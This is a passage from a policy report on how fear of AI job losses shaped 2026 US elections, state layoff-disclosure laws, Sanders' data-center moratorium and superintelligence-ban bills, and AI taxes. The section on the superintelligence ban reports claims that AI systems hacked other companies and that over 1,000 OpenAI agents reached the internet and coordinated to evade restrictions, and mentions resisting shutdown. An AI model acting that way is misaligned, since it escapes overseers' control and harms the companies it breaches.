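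The closest thing to an experiment came very late, on October 29, when Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, announced a $4 million campaign against four House Republicans in swing districts in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. The advertisements attacked the four Republicans for voting in May 2025 for a budget bill that would have blocked state AI regulation for ten years (Curi, 2026, *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*). Polls the group commissioned in the four districts found that voters minded this more than the disputes over data centers, and that they trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable by seven to ten points.

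All four Republicans lost, but they might have lost without the campaign. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and swing districts are the first to change hands in such a year. The campaign also began five days before the election, when many people had already voted. To learn whether the message worked, Tomorrow Together would have had to run the advertisements in some randomly chosen areas and not in others. Even then, it would have learned little about jobs, because the advertisements were about who may regulate AI companies.

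Jobs stayed in the background partly for practical reasons. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, points out that losses from AI are scattered, unlike the factory closures that devastated whole towns in the Midwest, and that unions represent only a small share of the office workers at risk. It is also much easier for a candidate to film in front of a half-built data center than to show voters the analysts a bank never hired.

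### What the money bought

Super PACs that focus on AI spent $72.3 million by Gage's count. Groups that oppose strict regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million. People did not expect this split in 2025, when the main industry group, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. By October, it had reported a quarter without any new donations, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Much of the money for groups that want more regulation also came from the AI industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm.

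*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's biggest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Gage lists two more competitive races that the group lost, in Montana and North Carolina, while Hashim considers South Carolina the only competitive race it entered. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that super PACs for the cryptocurrency and AI industries had together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, but much of their spending had nothing to do with AI.

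A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the AI money did. This suggests that the results were not a verdict on AI, although Public First read them as one. Public First backed candidates of both parties who supported safety rules. The four Democrats whom Gage names all won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047. Of the five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, the Republicans should have done better. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the winning Democrat and Public First backed a losing Republican.

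A third set of groups wanted to make accepting the industry's money a political liability. Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include AI workers and teachers' unions, targeted ten candidates between them, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both targeted. All ten lost, but nine were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost while his party was winning nearly everywhere, so the national swing cannot explain his defeat. One race is weak evidence, but it may make other Democrats more careful about whose money they take.

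### Forty votes against data centers

Voters' views were much clearer when they voted directly on data centers. Of 41 local measures, 40 went against development, according to J.P. Morgan figures cited in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large operators seeking tax breaks. Measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so these places were not a random sample. But big majorities nationwide told CBS News they would oppose a data center in their own community.

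These votes are weak evidence that voters feared job losses. A ban in Edgewater does not protect an insurance clerk there, because her employer can use a model that runs in Virginia. Residents were more immediately concerned about the cost of living near a data center. Fortune (2025) had described the same order of concerns a year earlier, after Democrats won in Virginia and New Jersey, with household electricity bills first and the worry that AI might destroy jobs second.

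When politicians mentioned jobs, they usually meant jobs at the data center itself. President Trump told mayors and governors that he would want a data center because "the jobs are enormous", in remarks that PBS broadcast. Data centers need many construction workers but few permanent staff, and candidates complained online about the lack of jobs, along with electricity costs, land and water, according to Brookings. So someone who wanted more jobs from a data center and someone who feared losing a job to AI could vote the same way, for different reasons that the ballots don't record.

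The votes still matter to AI developers. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned US data-center capacity. Stephanie Aliaga of J.P. Morgan expected delays and higher costs, though she noted that earlier attempts to slow construction had been temporary or had struggled to advance. In May, Hall had found almost no backlash against AI. By November a backlash had developed without the jump in unemployment that he thought would cause it.

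### Where the exposed workers live

If job losses become a major issue, they will start in Democratic areas. Of the 100 US counties whose workers are most exposed to AI, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, according to a Brookings analysis described in *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026). Democrats carried fewer than a fifth of all counties that year. The top 100 include Manhattan, the San Francisco Bay Area and the county around Seattle. Highly exposed counties lean Democratic because finance, software and professional firms cluster in large cities, which vote Democratic.

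The Brookings researchers call these counties hotbeds of agitated voters, but a well-paid programmer in Seattle may be exposed without being angry. The 2026 results don't show a distinct shift in exposed places. Hashim notes that Democrats won in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, states long considered beyond their reach. Those wins look more like a national reaction against the party in power than a response to AI exposure. Economists could check this by comparing how far votes shifted in exposed and unexposed counties, as Frey and colleagues did for robots in the 2016 election.

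The concentration of exposed office workers in California and New York may be awkward for Democrats. While Republicans held the White House and Congress, a worried office worker in Manhattan could blame Washington. If layoffs come, she may also blame her mayor and governor, who are probably Democrats. Exposure is also high in Arizona and Georgia, competitive states that Trump won in 2024, so anger among office workers could matter more in a presidential election than that concentration would suggest.

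### Both parties are divided

Republicans first argued about whether states may regulate AI at all. In the summer of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn reached a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz on the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, then abandoned it within a day, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts. Republicans then disagreed about data centers. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley and others in the party were worried about the spread of data centers and rising electricity rates, although the Trump administration had made building the centers a priority.

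*Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) reports that by August 2026 local opposition to data centers had grown so strong that Trump himself was defending the industry. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said that the companies had "dug their own graves" by failing to work with state and local governments. A Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, summarized by Brookings, found that both parties had turned against data centers and that Republicans were more negative than Democrats. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes how Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, ended up on the same side of the AI backlash as Sanders.

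This resembles the split that Anton Leicht predicted between Trump's populist supporters and his allies in the technology industry. But Leicht expected layoffs to cause it, and so far data centers and electricity bills have contributed more to it.

Opposing an unpopular government helped Democrats and hid their own differences. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted a national moratorium on new data centers. Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan openly supported construction while more than a dozen of her state's cities and counties halted it, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania changed his position and told voters he heard them. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress put forward a series of rival AI bills in the weeks before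 the election.

The donors want different things as well. Gage explains that the safety groups fear advanced AI itself and want both parties to support binding rules for developers. The populist groups think the problem is who controls AI, and they want Democrats to be known as the party that stands up to the industry. The two sides could agree on defeating Husted, but they will find it harder to agree on a law, especially one that needs Republican votes. But Hashim thinks such large majorities make strong rules for frontier developers much more likely. Irwin and colleagues expect the size of the victory to divide the party, because so many different kinds of Democrats won.

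Voters are less divided on regulating AI than politicians are. In a February survey by the University of Pennsylvania, nearly two-thirds of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both parties therefore have room to take up the issue, but the result doesn't show whether voters want protection for their jobs or lower electricity bills.

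### What politicians say in 33 parliaments

Other countries' parliaments show even less sign of a revolt over jobs. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. They narrowed these to 19,411 by searching for words related to AI and automation in many languages, then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick out 5,317 that connected AI with work.

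For each of the 5,317 speeches, the model recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted to do about it. The researchers did not give the model the speaker's party, though a speech can reveal it. On a main set of 538 speeches, the model and a human coder agreed 97.8% of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. On 190 deliberately difficult speeches, agreement with a second coder was 85.8%.

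Politicians are talking about AI and work more, but still rarely. Speeches on AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of these that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Together, these mean that speeches on AI and work roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

When speakers proposed a response, it was usually to use more AI:

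| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Support for firms, computing infrastructure, AI in public services |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Safeguards, a say for workers, bans, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, AI skills in schools |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income |

The second row overstates how often politicians proposed to protect jobs. The largest part of it, 36.1%, was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2% of the row, or about 6% of all responses. Job loss and insecure income accounted for more than half of what speakers said when they described AI as a threat, but few of their proposals were for saving jobs or paying the people who lose them.

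Compensation may be rare because there are few victims to compensate so far. Chueri and Törnberg suggest this themselves, and it fits the American labor data. It also means most parties would have little prepared if large job losses came suddenly, which is the situation Leicht warned about.

Party families differ little in how often they discuss AI and work, but they describe AI very differently. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat, and the party family usually proposed regulation. Greens also tended to describe AI as a threat, but they proposed regulation and investment about equally often. Social democrats, the traditional parties of organized labor, mentioned threat and opportunity at similar rates and on balance favored adoption. Liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats described AI as an opportunity in at least 80% of their speeches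 that took a clear view.

So did the radical right, which is odd given these parties' appeal to workers exposed to automation. Chueri and Törnberg think the radical right fits AI into what it already says about national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries. Workplace rules and a stronger voice for unions fit that message less well. These parties may also not need the issue, since the spread of robots won them votes while they talked mainly about immigration and trade.

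Parties in government were somewhat more positive about AI than parties in opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg adjusted for party family, country and year. Opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation. Chueri and Törnberg caution that the difference does not show that taking office changes a party's position. But a government is held responsible for growth and for its own AI projects, so a party that attacks AI in opposition may well soften its position once in power.

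Parliamentary speeches may not match the laws a party supports or what it says in a campaign. A party can praise AI in a budget debate and attack it on television. The records also stop in April 2026, before most of the American campaign. The researchers expect that visible job losses could change the pattern quickly and might give the radical right a reason to take up the issue.

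## Laws on layoffs, workplaces and AI development

Fear of AI job losses has produced several state laws that require employers to explain their layoffs, but hardly any that change how companies build AI. Two bills in Congress, neither of which has passed, would affect frontier developers far more. One would stop the construction of AI data centers, and the other would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI.

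The table lists the main measures, starting with those that would affect a frontier developer least.

| Measure | What triggers it | Status | Effect on how developers train, test or secure models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's question on layoff notices | A mass layoff or closure | In use since March 2025 | None |
| Connecticut's layoff disclosure | A mass layoff or closure | In force since October 2026 | None |
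| California's SB 951 | A mass layoff, relocation or closure caused by AI | Signed; in force from July 2027 | None |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Every year, for most larger employers | Passed the legislature in June 2026; unsigned in early September | None |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | AI-related layoffs | Introduced in both chambers | None |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (federal) | Job loss, with longer benefits at 8.5% unemployment | Introduced in October 2026 | None |
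| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (federal) | Takes effect on enactment | Introduced in both chambers | No new computing capacity; a later law would have to require review of models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (federal) | Takes effect on enactment | In a Senate committee | Pause on advanced AI, government review of models, ban on superintelligence |

### Why no layoff notice mentions AI

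In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's labor department to find out which mass layoffs involved AI. Employers filing a WARN notice must now say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, name the technology, as the National Law Review explains. None of the more than 160 companies that had filed notices by February 2026, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, reported that it had contributed, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

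AI may not have caused any of these layoffs. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers across the country cited AI for nearly 5% of the job cuts they announced. At that rate, about eight of the 160 New York companies would have ticked the box on their notices, and a count of zero would be very unlikely. But a few large companies can account for most of the cuts blamed on AI, so the share of companies that blame it is probably smaller. If it were 1%, there would be about a one in five chance that none of the 160 ticked the box.

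The rules also exclude many layoffs. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, explain that employers must file a notice for a mass layoff if it affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the site's staff, or at least 250 regardless of their share. An office of 700 could therefore dismiss 230 people in a month without filing a notice, if it was not closing or moving an operation. The hypothetical insurer would never have to file one because it dismisses nobody.

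Employers that do file decide for themselves whether AI contributed. If Amazon's chief executive was right that AI was not really behind its 14,000 office job cuts, leaving the box empty was accurate. An employer that cuts jobs to pay for data centers could also leave it empty in good faith, because no machine has taken over the work.

Employers who are unsure have little reason to tick the box, because doing so on a state form is more likely to attract reporters and unions than to impress investors. An official who suspected a false answer would have to show what the managers were thinking when they chose whom to dismiss. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

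The New York result is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, though it is good evidence of how well this method measures that effect. Before the state changed its form, Maurer (2025) warned in *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* that AI-related layoffs would be hard to identify.

### California and Connecticut copy the idea

California's law may have the same problem. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), a note from the employment law firm Littler, explains that SB 951 requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. "Causes" is arguably a stricter test than New York's "contributed", so employers may find it even easier to answer no.

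SB 951 keeps California's existing thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties. An employer that fails to give notice can owe up to 60 days of back pay and a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. These penalties were designed for employers that give no warning, and it is unclear how they would apply to one that gives otherwise proper notice but omits the information about AI.

The state must also publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement and study how AI affects hiring and the workplace. The summaries could easily show no displacement quarter after quarter. The study might be more useful, because it can cover people whom companies never hired.

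In Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 requires employers to say in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. Employers must also tell applicants when they use AI in hiring and other employment decisions, but they do not have to tell them whether they have fewer vacancies because of AI.

### Asking about jobs that nobody filled

The New York legislature passed a more ambitious bill in June 2026, the AI Labor Information Act. It would cover businesses with more than 50 employees and publicly traded companies of any size, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. They would have to report every year, even if they had laid no one off.

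The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) lists what employers would report under the bill, including jobs and hours lost or added because of AI and positions they chose not to refill. Employers would also describe their human oversight of AI and how they manage its risks. The state labor department would publish the results by industry, region and business size, and employers that fail to report would face penalties.

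Under this bill, the hypothetical insurer would have to report how many posts it left empty because of AI. The correct answer is 25 a year, the number it would have filled without AI. A manager might report all 40 empty posts to impress investors, or none to avoid attention. The state could fine the insurer for not filing, but it would struggle to show that any of these numbers was wrong.

The Business Council of New York State opposes the bill and calls the report "intensive". The AFL-CIO (the main US federation of unions), the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters urged Hochul to sign it. She had not signed it by September 4, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) appeared. Giella did not include the bill in a December account of state laws on AI layoffs.

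Hochul might well veto New York's AI workforce report bill. The CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*, written for heads of human resources, notes that she has vetoed other substantial AI bills under pressure from business. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she did so again in November, rejecting a bill that would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be wrong. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously, but trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies lobbied against it.

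Members of both parties in Congress also want better data. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. The bill would have companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the data. Representative Sara Jacobs, who co-leads the House version, says it would also produce data on hiring changes and retraining.

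Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a second bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys, let the Labor Department hire AI experts, and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. At a July hearing on the bill, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, proposed linking businesses' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, and adding each worker's occupation to the wage records. Researchers could then study job losses without relying on employers to name the cause. This seems the most useful proposal in these debates, though it would do little for a worker who wants to know why she lost her job.

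These disclosures would not require a frontier developer to change a model, but they could affect AI development later by making job losses more visible or by showing that the losses are small. Politicians could cite a credible quarterly figure in their arguments. Andy Hall's essay recommended better measurement while the labor market was still quiet.

### Longer benefits for people who lose jobs

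The main federal proposal for compensation came from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, 11 days before the midterms. His Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would let people collect unemployment benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The usual maximum is 26 weeks. The bill would also set national minimum standards for benefits, which now vary widely between states.

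Raising the national unemployment rate from 4.1% to 8.5% would take about 7.5 million more unemployed people. Hall's two-point threshold for a backlash would be reached at about 6.1%, so voters could be demanding much harsher laws before unemployment was high enough to trigger the longest benefits.

Other parts of the bill would not depend on a recession. A jobseeker's allowance would support people outside the ordinary system, including gig workers, and might reach some graduates who have never held a job. A Transition Wages program would pay people who lose their jobs to technological change while they learn new skills. Blake says it would last up to 26 additional weeks, and cites a Roll Call report that income support during retraining could last up to two years.

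Transition Wages would make it much more important to know why someone lost a job. An employer has little to gain by reporting on a state form that AI caused a layoff, but a dismissed claims clerk could gain months of income by showing that she lost her job because of AI. Officials would have to settle many disputes over such claims, as they once did for workers who said they had lost their jobs because of imports. If the cause is often unclear, some people will go without help because their employer had several reasons for dismissing them. Ordinary unemployment benefits largely avoid this problem because people laid off in a restructuring can claim them whether or not AI was involved.

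Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, co-sponsored the bill, which should help it once Democrats control the Senate in January, but it would still need President Trump's signature. Wyden proposed a separate tax package for data centers, partly to pay for such help. The benefits themselves would not restrict which models developers can train and release.

### Rules for employers who manage with AI

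Another group of laws limits how employers may use AI to manage people. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. In September 2026 he signed four workplace AI bills, including SB 951. Giella quotes Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, as saying the four bills show how states can begin to keep workplace AI under human control and limit surveillance.

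The European Union has a similar rule for people who work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. Under its 2024 directive on platform work, a human must make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account. Member countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they set most of the penalties themselves.

These rules prevent employers from letting AI act as a worker's boss but still allow them to replace the worker with AI. For example, a manager can personally review and sign 50 dismissal letters to claims clerks whose work AI will take over. Legislators may find these rules easier to pass than limits on replacement because they require employers to follow a procedure, not to keep anyone employed.

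A Chinese case comes closer to protecting the job itself. A technology company dismissed a map-data worker after replacing him with AI, and arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful in a decision that Beijing's labor authorities published in December 2025. Chinese law allows dismissal after a major change in circumstances, but the arbitrators held that the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not shift the consequences to the worker. If many courts took this view, companies would have to retrain or compensate more of the people they replace, though they could still leave vacancies unfilled.

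All these rules apply to employers. They might reduce demand for AI a little and lead developers to add record-keeping and approval steps to products for personnel departments. They would not affect how developers test new models for dangerous abilities.

### The White House against the states

The states have written most of these laws, and the Trump administration wants to override many of those on AI. After the Senate struck a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill, Trump issued an executive order that December. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also called for a proposed federal law that would override state AI rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

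An executive order cannot override a state law. Congress can do so by passing a law, and a court can block a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The order did not deter Connecticut, where Governor Ned Lamont signed Public Act 26-15 six months later and said that states could no longer wait for Washington. Newsom signed SB 951 in September 2026.

When Democrats take over Congress in January, the White House will need their votes to override state AI laws. Democrats might agree in exchange for national rules. Many employers would welcome that, and Goldfarb, the employment lawyer, told Giella that he wants a national standard for AI in employment. The effect on AI safety would depend on which state laws Congress overrode. The states' layoff forms hardly affect frontier developers, but SB 53, California's law on safety plans, does. If pressure over jobs led to a deal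 that replaced all state AI laws with national rules on layoffs, workers would gain some protection, but developers would have fewer safety duties than before.

### The data-center moratorium

On March 25, 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that addresses both jobs and safety. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would immediately stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI equipment.

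Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws on three subjects:

1. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release, to make sure they did not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
2. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, including through policies "to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence".
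3. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would also need the consent of local communities and have to create union jobs.

Because all three are required, neither a safety law nor a generous program for displaced workers would end the moratorium on its own. A developer that accepted government testing of its models still could not build until Congress had also dealt with job losses.

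The bill's opening section shows why Sanders thinks these subjects belong together. It quotes or describes ten business leaders and scientists, and six of the entries are about machines replacing workers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, while the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The bill also quotes a 2023 open letter whose signers asked, a few sentences apart, whether people should automate away all the jobs and whether they should risk losing control of civilization.

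The conditions are legally weaker than they look. The moratorium ends when a new law expressly ends it, and Congress would decide whether that law did enough to meet the conditions. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. The conditions are mainly useful politically, because they give unions, environmental groups and safety advocates a shared reason to oppose ending the moratorium until each group gains something.

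Developers could keep training models in the data centers they already have, and the bill itself would not require any testing. But they could not expand, and the ban on upgrades might stop them from installing newer chips. The bill also forbids exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, so developers could not easily build abroad with American equipment. To enforce the bill, the Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines or prison terms.

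Such a freeze might give Magma, the imaginary company in Karnofsky's nearcast, more time if it also kept American rivals from building larger data centers, but less time if a foreign rival had enough chips of its own.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version of the data center moratorium bill in June. When the bill was announced in March, she said that AI had caused more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025, a figure that appears to come from the reasons employers gave. The Associated Press expected the bill to fail in both chambers when it appeared, in a report that PBS carried as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Voters have since rejected data centers in dozens of local ballots, which may help the bill, though many of those voters were thinking about electricity.

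### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a much stronger bill on September 3. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Sanders and Casar's bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including development, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them. The United States would also seek international agreements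 to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

The summary does not mention jobs. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the two politicians instead base their case on recent failures to control AI. They cite admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that AI systems had hacked into other companies. They also cite the discovery in July that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had reached the internet and coordinated to get around their restrictions, which OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice.

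The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks is the kind most likely to replace office workers, so a ban on it would protect many jobs even if Congress cared only about extinction.

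The same definition may cover too much. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If so, the ban could apply to a product already on sale, which the new agency would then have to destroy. Supporters may want that, but the definition covers both systems capable of overthrowing governments and systems that write software and answer letters at a human level, and many people would ban only the first kind. Anton Leicht's worry that popular anger produces imprecise rules applies here, even though the bill's sponsors based their case on safety incidents rather than layoffs.

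In a Senate speech on December 2, Sanders called AI a national emergency and again demanded a pause and a ban. Only the president can formally declare a national emergency, so the speech had no legal effect, as Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders again raised the issue of jobs, saying that AI threatened the economy and might destroy many millions of them. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also named privacy, democracy and children's well-being, but that his greatest concern was the future of humanity. The bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January.

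### Do job fears lead to safety rules?

The laws passed so far aren't evidence that pressure over jobs produces safety rules. None of the layoff and workplace rules in force or signed by December 2026 sets requirements for how developers train, test or secure a frontier model. They apply to OpenAI and Anthropic only as employers. SB 53 does put safety duties on frontier developers, but its most visible supporters cared about children and the conduct of technology companies. Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 951 a year apart, and neither seems to have depended on the other to pass.

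Sanders is the best evidence for the claim. In October 2025 his office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. Five months later he wanted the government to approve AI products before release, and by September he wanted to ban superintelligence. His concern for workers may have led him to take AI seriously, and it gave him allies. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* describes him appearing with the heads of the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and the American Federation of Teachers while he campaigned for the moratorium.

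But Sanders also had reasons unrelated to jobs for taking this position. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that more than 200 groups, led by the environmental organization Food and Water Watch, had asked Congress for a moratorium in December 2025 because of electricity bills and the climate. Sanders was the first lawmaker to support them. Leading scientists had also told him that AI might escape human control, and by the time he proposed the ban, he was mainly citing AI agents that had already escaped it. He might have taken the same position without any job losses.

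Bipartisan support has so far gone mostly to mild measures. Republicans have joined Democrats on the bills to count AI layoffs. A Democrat and a Republican in the House also introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. The act would direct a federal standards agency to write guidelines for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams, a progressive news site, notes that companies could ignore them. The two bills that would seriously constrain frontier developers come from the left wing of the Democratic caucus.

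In January, Sanders is due to return as chair of the Senate committee that handles labor. He will be able to hold hearings on AI and jobs, where he could also ask developers about loss of control. The superintelligence ban would probably have to go through the Commerce Committee again, and Trump could veto it even if both chambers passed it.

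## Taxes on AI and automation

Governments raise most of their money from people's pay, so large job losses would cut their revenue just as more people needed help. In the United States, payroll taxes bring in about 36% of federal tax revenue and individual income taxes about 49%, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income, so roughly three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from wages and retirement income.

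Labor's share of the economy is also falling. The International Business Times reported in December that pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This figure leaves out the earnings of self-employed people. Many more Americans worked for themselves in 1929, as farmers and shopkeepers, so the share of income that people earn by working has probably fallen more since then than it appears.

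The decline in labor's share began long before today's AI. In US businesses outside farming, it fell from 63% in 1980 to 56% in 2017, according to *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, rejects this whole account, including the claim that AI is speeding up the decline. A smaller labor share also doesn't necessarily mean less revenue. If it fell from 50.5% to 49.6% in a year when the economy grew by 5% in current dollars, total pay would still rise by about 3%.

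### What a million lost jobs would cost

Suppose AI companies sell $50 billion of services a year and the government taxes those sales at 5%. If customers don't cut back, the tax raises $2.5 billion a year.

Now suppose a million office workers stop earning for a year. Each is single and was paid $80,000. Each would have paid about $8,800 in federal income tax, and worker and employer together would have paid $12,240 in payroll taxes:

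1,000,000 × ($8,800 + $12,240) ≈ $21 billion

The AI tax would replace about 12% of the $21 billion loss. That would cover the lost taxes from about 119,000 people, fewer than the 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. Replacing the whole loss would take a rate of 42%, even if customers kept buying as much AI at the higher price.

But the employers have saved about $86 billion in pay and payroll taxes. If all of it became taxable profit and they paid the full 21% corporate rate, the government would get back about $18 billion, and the AI tax would nearly close the remaining gap. Large companies often pay much less, however. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University, gives effective rates of 1.4% to 7.9% for Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. At 5%, the government would recover only about $4 billion. Employers would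 also spend some of their savings on AI from companies that make no profit. In this example, how the government taxes ordinary profits matters much more than whether it has a special tax on AI.

A tax on AI sales also works worst when AI is cheap. If an employer replaces an $80,000 worker with a service that costs $5,000 a year, a 5% tax brings in $250, while the government loses $21,000.

### Does the tax code favor machines?

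Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxes labor at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reforms. About half of the decline came from more generous depreciation rules, which let a company deduct the cost of a machine sooner.

The economists calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labor and 27% on capital, and that moving to them would raise employment by 4%. If Congress could not change either rate, the next best policy would be a tax of about 10% on using machines for tasks that people do relatively well, which would raise employment by 1.1%.

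The hypothetical insurer shows how such a tax would work. A claims clerk costs $60,000 a year, and software that does the same work costs $57,000. A 10% tax raises the cost of the software to $62,700, so the insurer keeps the clerk. The country loses little, because the software would have saved only $3,000 a year. If the software costs $20,000, the insurer buys it anyway and pays $2,000 in tax. An automation tax therefore saves jobs only where AI is slightly cheaper than people, and there may be fewer such jobs as AI gets cheaper.

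Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation objects in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* that companies can already deduct wages in full, so letting them deduct a machine in full treats the two alike. That is right about the company's income tax, but employers also pay payroll tax on a clerk and none on software.

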